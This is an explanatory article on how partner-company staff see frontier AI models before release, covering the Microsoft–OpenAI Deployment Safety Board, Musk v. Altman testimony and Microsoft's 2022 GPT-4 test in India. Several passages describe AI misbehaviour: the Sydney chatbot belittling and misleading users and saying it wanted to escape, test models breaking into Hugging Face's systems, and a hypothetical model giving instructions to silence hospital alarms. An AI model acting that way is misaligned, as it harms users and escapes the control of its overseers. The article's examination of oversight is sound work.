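# Partner-company staff as witnesses to frontier AI deployment decisions

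## What partner staff see before a model is public

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable available at the time. Few companies train such models, and those that do rarely bring them to the public alone. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, has relied on Microsoft for money and computers since 2019. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells them partly through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company that trains a model is its developer, and a separate company that funds, hosts, resells or builds products on the model under contract is a partner.

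Partner staff, the partner's employees, have no employment contract with the developer, but some of them work with a model weeks or even months before customers do. They may notice a danger or a missing test before a deployment decision, meaning a decision to expose people outside the two companies to the model, including in a small test on live users. How much they notice depends largely on what their employer has bought from the developer.

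### How the companies divide the work

Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power, and a developer seldom owns enough of it. A cloud company, which rents out computers in its data centres, can supply the rest and may also invest in the developer. In return, it usually gets a licence to run the model in its own products and to sell other businesses access to it. Those businesses generally connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers.

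The arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI has all of these elements. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to The Indian Express. Its stake was roughly 27 percent after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and had fallen to 24 percent by September 2026. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which draws on a regulatory filing and TechCrunch reporting, puts Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at $10 billion for the quarter that ended on 30 September. That is close to 11 percent of Microsoft's sales. Microsoft did not say how much came from cloud fees and how much from its share of OpenAI's revenue. The figure matters to partner staff because a postponed launch can cost both the developer and their own employer money.

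The terms in force in late 2026 date from April of that year. According to Microsoft (2026), its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032, but OpenAI may now license them to others too. OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot support the necessary capabilities and chooses not to. OpenAI may also sell all its products on any other cloud. It pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, while Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own. TechCrunch has put OpenAI's share at 20 percent, but neither company has confirmed that figure.

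An older agreement bears more directly on what Microsoft's staff may look at. Microsoft (2025) stated in October 2025 that it held rights to the weights of OpenAI's models (the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour), to their architecture, and to the code for running and fine-tuning them. It also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods and to models meant only for OpenAI's internal use. These research rights were to last until 2030, or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical stage at which AI matches human ability in most tasks, if that came sooner. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* notes that the two companies scrapped the exclusivity terms tied to AGI in April 2026. Microsoft did not state which of the other rights survived, and both of its announcements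 are summaries of a contract, so it is unclear whether its researchers may still examine a model that OpenAI keeps for itself.

Anthropic sells its models through several clouds. Amazon and Google, which have both invested in the company, resell its models through Bedrock and Vertex AI respectively, and Microsoft sells Claude models through Foundry. It is less clear than in Microsoft's case what Amazon's or Google's staff may inspect behind the interface. When Anthropic announced its most restricted model in April 2026, it named the clouds and the prices but did not say what the cloud companies' staff could inspect.

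OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly share partners. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and would distribute OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, and that OpenAI had arranged to run its services on Google's cloud. An Amazon engineer could therefore handle unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, under separate confidentiality terms.

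### What staff learn at each stage

Among partner staff, data-centre engineers see the earliest signs of a new model. Microsoft (2023), in a response to questions from the British government, described collaborating closely with OpenAI during the development of new frontier models on Azure supercomputers. Engineers in such an arrangement can see how many chips a training run uses and for how long, so they can roughly estimate the model's size, but they do not ordinarily learn what it can do. Microsoft's engineers can probably see less now. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained its 2026 flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 chips at its own Stargate site in Texas.

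Researchers may receive an early snapshot, a saved version of a model that the developer is still training or adjusting. In the best-known case, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research experimented with an early version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it, and published the results in March 2023 as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Over about a month they repeatedly asked the model to draw a unicorn in a graphics language, and the drawings improved, so they could see how fast the model was changing as well as what it could do. Because they did not have full details of the training data, they had to assume that the model might already have seen any standard test.

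Companies fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples, to adapt it to a product or a style of answer. Staff who do this work can compare the model before and after the change and may discover that a safeguard has weakened. The rights to weights and code that Microsoft described in 2025 would permit quite deep inspection. But a company's rights do not automatically give each employee permission to inspect the model, and nobody can tell from the weights why the developer trained the model as it did or which warnings its staff raised.

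Partner staff probably learn most about a model's dangers during safety testing, when red teams (testers who imitate attackers) try to make it misbehave. Before Microsoft opened a limited preview of Bing Chat, its search chatbot that ran on GPT-4, its testers worked with OpenAI on the model. Experts then tested the finished application in many further rounds. Microsoft told the British government that teams prepared detailed records of risks, tests and countermeasures for the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint Microsoft–OpenAI body for reviewing models before release, and that Microsoft then conducted its own review.

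A tester at a partner company sees concrete failures and whether a countermeasure stopped them, but has less access to the developer's own risk assessment. The tester may contribute a page to that assessment without reading the rest or learning what the developer concluded. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before that model's release, OpenAI promised fuller test results in the system card, the public safety report that accompanies a model at launch. It is not public whether OpenAI's outside testers received those results earlier.

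In a live test, which Microsoft calls a flight, some ordinary users of a product receive a new version while the rest keep the old one. The 2022 test of an early GPT-4 model in India was one such test. Product staff can see which users have which version and how often it fails. For Bing Chat, Microsoft built partly automated measurements of harmful content, claims unsupported by the sources, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. A product engineer usually cannot tell from these measurements whether reviewers at both companies approved the test.

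Microsoft's support staff read complaints from users of Microsoft's products, and during the Bing preview Microsoft extended its tests as new problems appeared. ChatGPT users complain to OpenAI. A fault in the underlying model can look like a few isolated cases to either company unless somebody combines their records.

A launch also needs people who have no part in testing, such as sales staff, engineers who reserve computing capacity, and announcement writers. Sweetman and Moneypenny's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) announced the model on Microsoft's Azure blog on 3 September 2026, the same day that OpenAI released the model and its *Safety overview* (2026). Some Microsoft staff evidently knew in advance, although neither company has said when those staff found out.

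People who schedule launches see that a date has moved but often don't know why. Astra came out some weeks late because OpenAI had paused work in the summer, after other models it was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported this explanation, which OpenAI gave journalists on 1 September. There is no public record of when OpenAI's partners heard it.

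Partner staff see even less of what a developer's directors discuss. In November 2023 OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the company on behalf of its nonprofit parent and was separate from the DSB, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that the decision had surprised him. The Indian Express reported from the trial that he had asked board members what the phrase meant and felt they could have told him which incidents lay behind it. A Microsoft engineer several levels below Nadella would probably have learned no more than he did.

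### Who had the restricted models of 2026

In 2026 both developers held back models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave selected organisations access first. Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, which it did not plan to make generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the partners that would use the model for defensive security work: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which the announcement does not name. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

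Anthropic published some of the conditions:

- Partners were to look for weaknesses in their own important systems, and to share information with one another as far as they were able.
- Anthropic would cover up to $100 million of usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that they sent to the model and $125 per million that it produced.
- Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.
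- The organisations that joined in June first had to meet security requirements, which Anthropic did not set out.

Neither announcement includes the confidentiality terms, so outsiders cannot tell what a Cisco employee, for example, is allowed to say about the model's behaviour, or to whom.

Most of these people use a finished model. They see what it can do, including capabilities the public may never get, but they see little of the decision to release it. Microsoft's staff use Anthropic's model as customers, but they have also tested OpenAI's models before release and prepared them for sale.

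Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 also went only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and on 6 October Anthropic announced that members of Project Glasswing would move into the "Specialized Access" tier of a larger programme. The US government at one point suspended all access to Mythos 5 under export control rules, and Anthropic later restored it for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. During the suspension, a partner's employee who had noticed a fault could not have reproduced it on the model.

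The restriction on the general GPT-6 Astra model lasted only days. OpenAI announced on 1 September that a small group of "alpha testers" would be the first to use its advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Forlini reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. On 3 September OpenAI released the model itself to a limited set of organisations in that programme, called Daybreak Access, and Microsoft began to offer it through its own Limited Access Program. By 9 September Amazon was selling it to customers generally on Bedrock, according to Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra de OpenAI ya está disponible en Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Amazon's engineers must have had the model somewhat earlier to install it, but how much earlier is not public.

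The advanced cybersecurity functions stayed restricted for longer. OpenAI had planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, the lower of two approval tiers, but the terms on its help pages in late November 2026 still limited the version of Astra that refuses fewer security requests to organisations in the higher tier, Daybreak Red. OpenAI reviews each applicant, and a purchase alone does not guarantee access. Approved organisations may use Daybreak only for security work on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell the access or build it into products for customers.

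OpenAI runs a separate partner programme for companies that do want to build such products, in which its engineers help with construction and testing. It lists Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, as a member. On the help page, OpenAI also explains how to contact support when the model blocks a harmless request, but it gives no address for a customer's employee who thinks the model itself is dangerous.

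### Duty, channel and protection

"Whistleblowing" covers several legal positions that need separate names. A reporting duty is a legal or contractual obligation to give specified information to a specified recipient. A reporting channel is a hotline, portal, committee or authority that accepts reports from a given group of people. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation, such as dismissal, against the person who made it.

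In an invented example, Meera is an engineer at a cloud company that is about to resell a developer's new model. During a pre-launch test, the model gives her instructions for silencing the alarms on a hospital's patient monitors.

A partner-company employee might have signed an agreement, on joining the project, to inform the developer's head of safety of any dangerous output within a day. But the developer's reporting portal might be open only to the developer's own employees, and she might have no address for the head of safety. If she did get the message through, she might have no legal protection against being dismissed by her employer.

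Suppose instead that the developer runs a web form open to anybody. Meera can now report through it, but she has signed nothing that obliges her to, and her employer may treat a report as a breach of confidentiality and punish her for it.

Or suppose her country forbids retaliation against any employee who warns a public authority of a danger to health. The law then protects Meera if she writes to one, but does not require her to, and none of the authorities has an office that accepts reports about a model not yet on sale.

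## The joint Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Most of what outsiders know about the design of the DSB comes from the paper Microsoft prepared for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The paper is dated 26 October, three weeks before OpenAI's directors voted to dismiss Altman. Nearly everything else comes from a lawsuit and from people who fell out with Altman.

### How the review was meant to work

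The two companies established the board's processes in 2021, when no law required such a review. According to Microsoft, they agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review. A model that reached one had to go to the DSB before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which presumably means its later use in a product such as Bing.

The teams that wrote the papers for the review included results from adversarial testing and outside evaluators where they thought it appropriate. They worked from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (its internal rules for AI products) and OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. The review also covered "model capability discovery", Microsoft's term for trying to find out what the model could do. By October 2023, several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the process.

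Microsoft's own review came afterwards and covered the finished product. A product can have filters and limits that the bare model lacks, so Microsoft tested whether those worked before it released anything. Difficult questions could go up to its Responsible AI Council, which company president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott co-chaired.

Microsoft's description of the DSB does not name the members, give the number of seats each company had, or specify the thresholds. It also does not cover voting or what happened if one company wanted to release a model and the other did not. Neither company appears to have published a charter, a list of decisions or any minutes since.

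People who describe the Deployment Safety Board's work speak of it approving features, so the DSB evidently gave or withheld consent. But Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 model on users in India in 2022 without that consent, so a missing approval did not by itself stop a launch. Nothing in Microsoft's description required the DSB to tell OpenAI's board of directors about its decisions, and the directors' later complaints suggest they did not receive regular reports.

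Helen Toner, one of those directors, testified that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Toner probably meant the DSB. She also compared making AI models to alchemy, because nobody had a clear-cut way to test whether one was safe. Even a careful review in 2022 would therefore have rested largely on judgement.

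### Musk v. Altman and its witnesses

Toner gave that testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a for-profit business. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought the case in 2024. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) recounts that he accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission. The trial ran for three weeks in April and May 2026 at the federal court in Oakland, California. Safety reviews were a side issue, which Musk's lawyers used mainly to attack Altman's honesty.

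On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. She had told the jurors that clearing OpenAI would also clear Microsoft, which was accused of aiding and abetting. Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled anyone about the DSB.

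Almost everyone involved had something to gain or lose. Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, and he wanted OpenAI's conversion reversed and Altman and Brockman removed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI (2025) argued in a court filing that Musk left only after his co-founders refused to give him control, and that he never came close to paying the $1 billion he had pledged. Musk's lawyers pointed out that Brockman's stake in the company was worth about $30 billion.

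Microsoft also had a large interest. GeekWire reported from the trial that in January 2023 Smith sent the company's directors a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. In court, Microsoft had a reason to seem distant from OpenAI's decisions, and Lopatto noticed that its lawyers kept asking witnesses to confirm that it had not been present at various events. When Microsoft wrote to the British government in 2023, it had a reason to seem close to OpenAI, because a close partnership on safety made a good impression on people who were considering AI rules. Both accounts could be true, but the 2023 paper promotes the partnership as well as describing it.

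### Three enhancements and one approval

The best-known dispute about the DSB is over what it had approved. In the winter of 2022, apparently in December, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which was not yet public. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

This account comes from a book by Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, who relied on insiders. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises an excerpt from the book. TBPN Digest (2025), a weaker source, adds that Toner found out by asking for the documentation. The two summaries agree, but both probably come from Hagey, so they should count as one source. Neither identifies the three enhancements, and an outsider cannot check the count without the DSB's papers.

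Altman might have innocently confused a review under way with a finished one, or repeated something a colleague had told him. Toner said in 2024 that Altman could always give an innocuous explanation for any one incident, but that after years of this the four directors who dismissed him could no longer believe what he told them. Fortune (2024) reported her remarks, and OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment.

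Altman answered in court, though in general terms. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. Under cross-examination, he described a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion between himself and the directors. He did not discuss the three enhancements, according to KTVU's account of his testimony.

Whatever Altman intended, the directors had no routine way to check his statement. Toner testified that the company often left them uninformed about major developments. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. The launch was in November 2022, only weeks before the conversation about GPT-4.

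The people who prepared the DSB's papers must have known at the time which enhancements it had approved, and since the review was joint, some of them probably worked at Microsoft. But they had no reason to know what Altman had told OpenAI's directors, so they may not have suspected that it differed from the DSB's decision. Toner could compare his account with the decision because she had attended the meeting and then obtained the papers.

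### Whether a model needed a review at all

A later dispute was about which models had to go to the DSB. In recorded testimony that the court heard on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute, said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she replied "no". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the exchange, drawing on reporting by The Verge.

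The same episode seems to appear in a 52-page memo by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then its chief scientist and a director. He sent the memo to the three independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, before they dismissed Altman. One section is headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive who may have been its general counsel at the time. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a revised version of GPT-4. The heading implies that Murati had checked what Altman told her about Kwon's opinion, most likely by asking Kwon, and found that it differed from Kwon's real opinion.

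The memo is not independent evidence for what Murati described. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy showed this when she questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, as recorded in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. All the screenshots in that part of the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever had believed her. He had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and he conceded that he had not really known whether Altman was for or against sending it there. Asked whether relying on Murati had been a mistake, he said that second-hand knowledge can be useful but is "an invitation for further investigation".

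Murati's own testimony is stronger because she described, under oath, what Altman had said to her directly. The best evidence of the legal department's view, though, would be Kwon's own account or a written opinion. It matters somewhat that Murati now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, but her complaint was consistent with the rest of her evidence. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her as worried that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite.

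Altman's reply was again general. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, according to Axios. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people he did business with, he said he did not think so. OpenAI also called Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, who said that in his experience the company had not put profit before safety. But Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors in August 2024, after both disputes, so his experience has little bearing on them.

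The dispute exposes a weakness in using thresholds. Developers often improve a model in small steps, and an executive can usually argue that the new version is close enough to the old one to need no further review. Somebody then has to decide whether the executive is right, but Microsoft's paper does not specify who. Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, seems from her account to have been prepared to accept a ruling from the company's lawyers. A Microsoft engineer who noticed that GPT-4 Turbo had no DSB paperwork could not have told from that alone whether someone had broken a rule.

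### Who reviews releases now

It is uncertain whether the DSB still exists. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the process to evolve. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and the two companies changed their contract that month and again in April 2026. Neither appears to have announced whether the board has been closed or will be kept. Microsoft still has a licence to OpenAI's models, so it has reason to want an early look at them. But OpenAI can now sell through any cloud, which makes a board shared with one partner less suitable than before, because Amazon would hardly want Microsoft to help decide when Amazon may sell a model.

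Kolter chairs OpenAI's own safety committee, which dates from 2024 and has four members. Fortune (2025) reported on the commitments that OpenAI made about the committee to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, as part of its restructuring. Under these commitments, decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, and he may attend all meetings of the business's own board as an observer. He also has access to the information that board receives about safety decisions. Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed the powers the committee already had.

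Those arrangements would have helped Toner in 2022, because a director with a right to safety information doesn't have to rely on the chief executive's summary. But the committee is not very separate from the business. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that the foundation had eight directors in May 2026, including Altman, and that all but Kolter also sat on the board of the business, Courthouse News reported. Altman left the committee in 2024, but the three members other than Kolter are also OpenAI directors, so they presumably help to run the business whose releases they review.

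Kolter estimated in court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, below the committee. Their teams build the models' safeguards, prepare for dangerous capabilities, write the policies on how models should behave and investigate problems. These OpenAI employees are the people most likely to notice if OpenAI skips a step in a release. Microsoft's staff have no evident part in the committee's review.

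The 2023 account is still the most detailed guide to Microsoft's process, though some of it may be out of date. Besides the product review and the Responsible AI Council, it described an AI Red Team independent of the groups building models and products. Microsoft was then introducing a requirement that this team test every generative AI product the company classed as high-risk. Microsoft later decided to offer GPT-6 Astra through its own Limited Access Program, which suggests that it still decides separately who may use a model but reveals little about the tests behind those decisions.

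The contract lets OpenAI's safety decisions limit what Microsoft can sell. In May 2026, Microsoft's lawyer asked Altman what rights Microsoft would have if OpenAI decided not to sell a technology. Altman replied that Microsoft may commercialise only what OpenAI itself commercialises, alone or with other partners. If OpenAI held something back for safety reasons, "Microsoft doesn't get that either." An objection from Microsoft can presumably keep a model out of Microsoft's own products. Without an account of the DSB's voting rules, it is unclear whether such an objection could ever have stopped OpenAI from releasing the model elsewhere.

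### Whether an employee could bring a matter to the board

Neither company appears to have described a way for individual employees to raise concerns with the DSB. An employee on a team that prepared the board's papers could include a concern in them, but the manager who edited the papers could take it out. An employee outside those teams would have had to persuade a team member or someone more senior to raise the concern.

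Suppose Meera, the invented cloud engineer who got instructions for silencing hospital alarms, works at Microsoft. Her division has a designated lead for responsible AI and probably some "champs", colleagues who help with the same work. They deal with a corporate vice president and with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. If those people took her seriously, the matter might reach the Responsible AI Council, and Smith or Scott could certainly call OpenAI. This route is reasonable when everyone agrees there is a problem. It works much less well if her vice president wants to release the product by the end of the month, because he is one of the people she has to go through.

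OpenAI's own staff were closer to the decisions, but seniority still mattered. Murati could question what Altman told her because she was chief technology officer and could talk to Kwon as an equal. A junior engineer who heard that the lawyers had excused a model from safety review would most likely have believed it. Sutskever, a co-founder who already knew the directors, bypassed Altman and went to them. Even so, he sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

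## The 2022 test of an early GPT-4 model in India

In 2022, months before OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft showed output from an early version of the model to some Bing users in India. The DSB had not reviewed the test beforehand. Microsoft first told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that the Indian tests did not use any OpenAI model, but it confirmed both points in 2024, after his article reported them.

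Many of the other claims people repeat about the test have weaker support. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test under oath. Other insiders spoke to reporters, often about what they had heard from colleagues, and some of the most striking claims are inferences from dates.

### From Sydney to the GPT-4 flight

Microsoft had been testing a chatbot, code-named Sydney, on Bing users in India since late 2020. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, quotes a Microsoft spokesperson, Caitlin Roulston, who confirmed the early tests and said that the feature used "earlier models", but did not name them. The chatbot looked much like the one Microsoft launched in 2023, including a blue orb in the chat window, according to a report by The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Has Been Secretly Testing Its Bing Chatbot 'Sydney' For Years*. If Microsoft changed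 the underlying model, users would have had no obvious way to tell.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said the test markets were "Mostly India and Indonesia" in a tweet that a reader copied under a newsletter post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Parakhin said that Sydney had been running for a year, but by Roulston's date it had been running for more than two. Parakhin may have been thinking of a later version.

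In 2022 the Bing team ran a test that included GPT-4 on some of its users. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told Roose that the test was small and "mixed in results from an early version of the model" that became GPT-4. Even a small share of a search engine's users can be a lot of people, and Roose's article does not give the number of users, the dates of the test or the name of the person who authorised it.

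Shaw also said that the DSB had not reviewed the tests beforehand but that the tests received approval later, though he did not say when. It is unclear whether the approval covered the Indian test retroactively or only the wider release that followed. Even if it covered the test, it came too late to protect the people who had already used the model.

Engineers may not have thought of a small flight as a release. Product teams run such tests constantly, and Microsoft did not explain in its 2023 description of the DSB whether a test on a few live users counted as a release or a "downstream deployment". But Shaw did not claim the flight was exempt, and the later approval suggests somebody thought the flight needed approval.

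### A complaint on Microsoft's own forum

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT launched, a user named Deepa Gupta started a thread on Microsoft Answers, the company's support forum. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* gives the thread's title as "this AI chatbot “Sidney” is misbehaving". Gupta wrote that the chatbot had become rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that this was useless and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed."

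The chatbot also wrote, "I do not learn or change from your feedback," in a passage that Willison reproduced in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*. Gupta was angry by then and had sworn at it, so this was hardly a typical search session, but some users of a public search engine will be angry too.

Other users joined the thread. One wanted the bot "removed or fixed completely", according to Semafor. On 5 December somebody posted an argument with the chatbot over who owned Twitter. The chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still Twitter's chief executive and accused the user of spreading disinformation. Al-Sibai recounts the exchange in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*.

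A customer service representative replied to Gupta that she was not quite sure she understood the post and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" It seems nobody had told her Bing was testing a chatbot. That is an inference from a single reply, but it would explain why the complaint went no further, because she could not have passed it to a team she did not know existed.

The thread was public and several journalists read it, so there is no real doubt that users complained. It is less certain that the chatbot wrote exactly what they posted. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though he thought they resembled the ones people received in 2023. Microsoft did not comment when Mollman asked about Gupta's exchange.

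### The launch in February 2023

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened a limited preview. Within days, users were publishing hostile or bizarre conversations with it. In one with Roose, the chatbot called itself Sydney and said that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab." That may well be true, but Microsoft had also tested a chatbot on ordinary users outside the lab, and a description of similar behaviour had been on its forum for more than two months.

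Parakhin had not seen it. In a tweet that month he wrote that Sydney had run in several markets with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". His team had focused on accuracy, security and what he called responsible AI issues. On the social network Mastodon, Ben Schmidt, an executive at the information cartography company Nomic, drew attention to the thread, and Marcus wrote about it the next day. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis, Semafor reported.

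Parakhin's retraction is the closest thing to a public account from the people who ran the tests, but it covers only the complaints. He did not say whether the users who complained had been talking to GPT-4, and Microsoft had not yet admitted that any Indian user had.

Semafor's reporter thought executives could be excused for missing a few forum posts, but not for being surprised, since chatbots were known to go wrong when users provoked them. Microsoft's own Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, had become racist and abusive in less than a day. Gupta's complaint was more useful than that general lesson because it described the product Microsoft was about to launch, or a closely related one.

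In February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, then began to relax the limit. Jordi Ribas, its corporate vice president for search and AI, explained that very long chats could confuse the underlying model and produce a tone "that we did not intend". The company could probably have set the same limit before the launch if someone on the Bing team had read the thread and taken it seriously.

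### How the test became known

Some people at OpenAI knew about the Indian test long before the public did. According to Roose, some employees believed Microsoft was testing a version of Bing with GPT-4. "Believed" suggests they had worked this out or heard it from someone, and that Microsoft had not formally told them.

OpenAI director Tasha McCauley reportedly learned of the test by accident, when an employee asked her after a board meeting about "the breach" in India. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in an investigation of Altman, which The New Yorker published in April 2026 and which they discussed on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to Madhyamam's summary of their findings on India, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), Altman had not mentioned the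 test during the meeting.

According to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Keach Hagey's earlier book also says Altman failed to tell the directors about the test. This may have been at the winter 2022 meeting where he made his claim about the three enhancements. Hagey and The New Yorker could have relied on some of the same insiders, so their agreement adds only a little evidence. Neither summary establishes when Altman learned of the test. Madhyamam adds that nobody disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership at the time. If "leadership" includes Altman, he may not have told the directors because he did not know about the test.

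The public learned of the test in June 2024 from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. He helped organise an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for more freedom to speak about risks. He cited the test to Roose as an example of safety procedures that rarely seemed to slow anything down.

Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft went ahead without the DSB's approval. He did not claim to have seen the test or the DSB's papers. He had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which barred former staff from criticising the company, and was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. This makes it unlikely that he invented the story, but his account is still hearsay.

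In the original version of the article, which the NZ Herald republished, Shaw, speaking for Microsoft, said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, with the approval of "a predecessor to the safety board".

Microsoft's denial weakened Kokotajlo's claim somewhat while it stood. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out that the Indian test was his only specific complaint in the article, and that Microsoft said it had not happened. Platformer said readers who expected startling revelations would probably be disappointed, but added that confidentiality agreements might explain why the group offered so little detail. Kokotajlo had no document to rebut the denial, since the flight records were at Microsoft.

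After publication Microsoft looked again and reversed itself. "After more research," Shaw said, the company had found the flight. The Times added this to Roose's article, along with the sentence that Microsoft had "confirmed Mr. Kokotajlo’s allegations". Shaw's statement does not go quite that far. It supports Kokotajlo's account to different degrees:

- **An early GPT-4 model was in the Indian test.** Microsoft confirmed this.
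- **The DSB had not approved the test in advance.** Microsoft confirmed this too, and Campbell later testified to it.
- **The DSB found out through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users.** Kokotajlo reported this, apparently from what others had told him. Microsoft has not confirmed it.
- **The DSB then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.** This is also Kokotajlo's report. The later approval fits it, but the DSB might have asked for changes first.

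It is also unclear when the DSB found out. The "reports" might have been complaints from India in late 2022, in which case the DSB could have acted before the launch. They might also have been the press coverage of February 2023, when Bing was already in a limited preview and the DSB could only have slowed the expansion.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, supported Kokotajlo's general impression. He told The New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored", Madhyamam reported. Hilton had signed the same open letter as Kokotajlo, so the two may well have discussed the incident. His remark is evidence of how the matter looked to a researcher inside OpenAI, but not of what the DSB's members discussed.

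Madhyamam also put the reversal in the wrong year. Microsoft told The New York Times that GPT-4 had not been used in the test, then reversed itself after the newspaper published its article in June 2024. Madhyamam placed the confirmation after The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026, which makes it look as if Microsoft kept up a false denial for nearly two years. No public evidence shows that the first denial was deliberately false, and Shaw's mention of "more research" suggests that he answered before anyone had checked the records properly.

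Another claim in the same coverage is that Indians were the first real users exposed to GPT-4 without their knowledge. Microsoft has not confirmed that India came first. The users quite likely did not know, since the company did not acknowledge the test until 2024.

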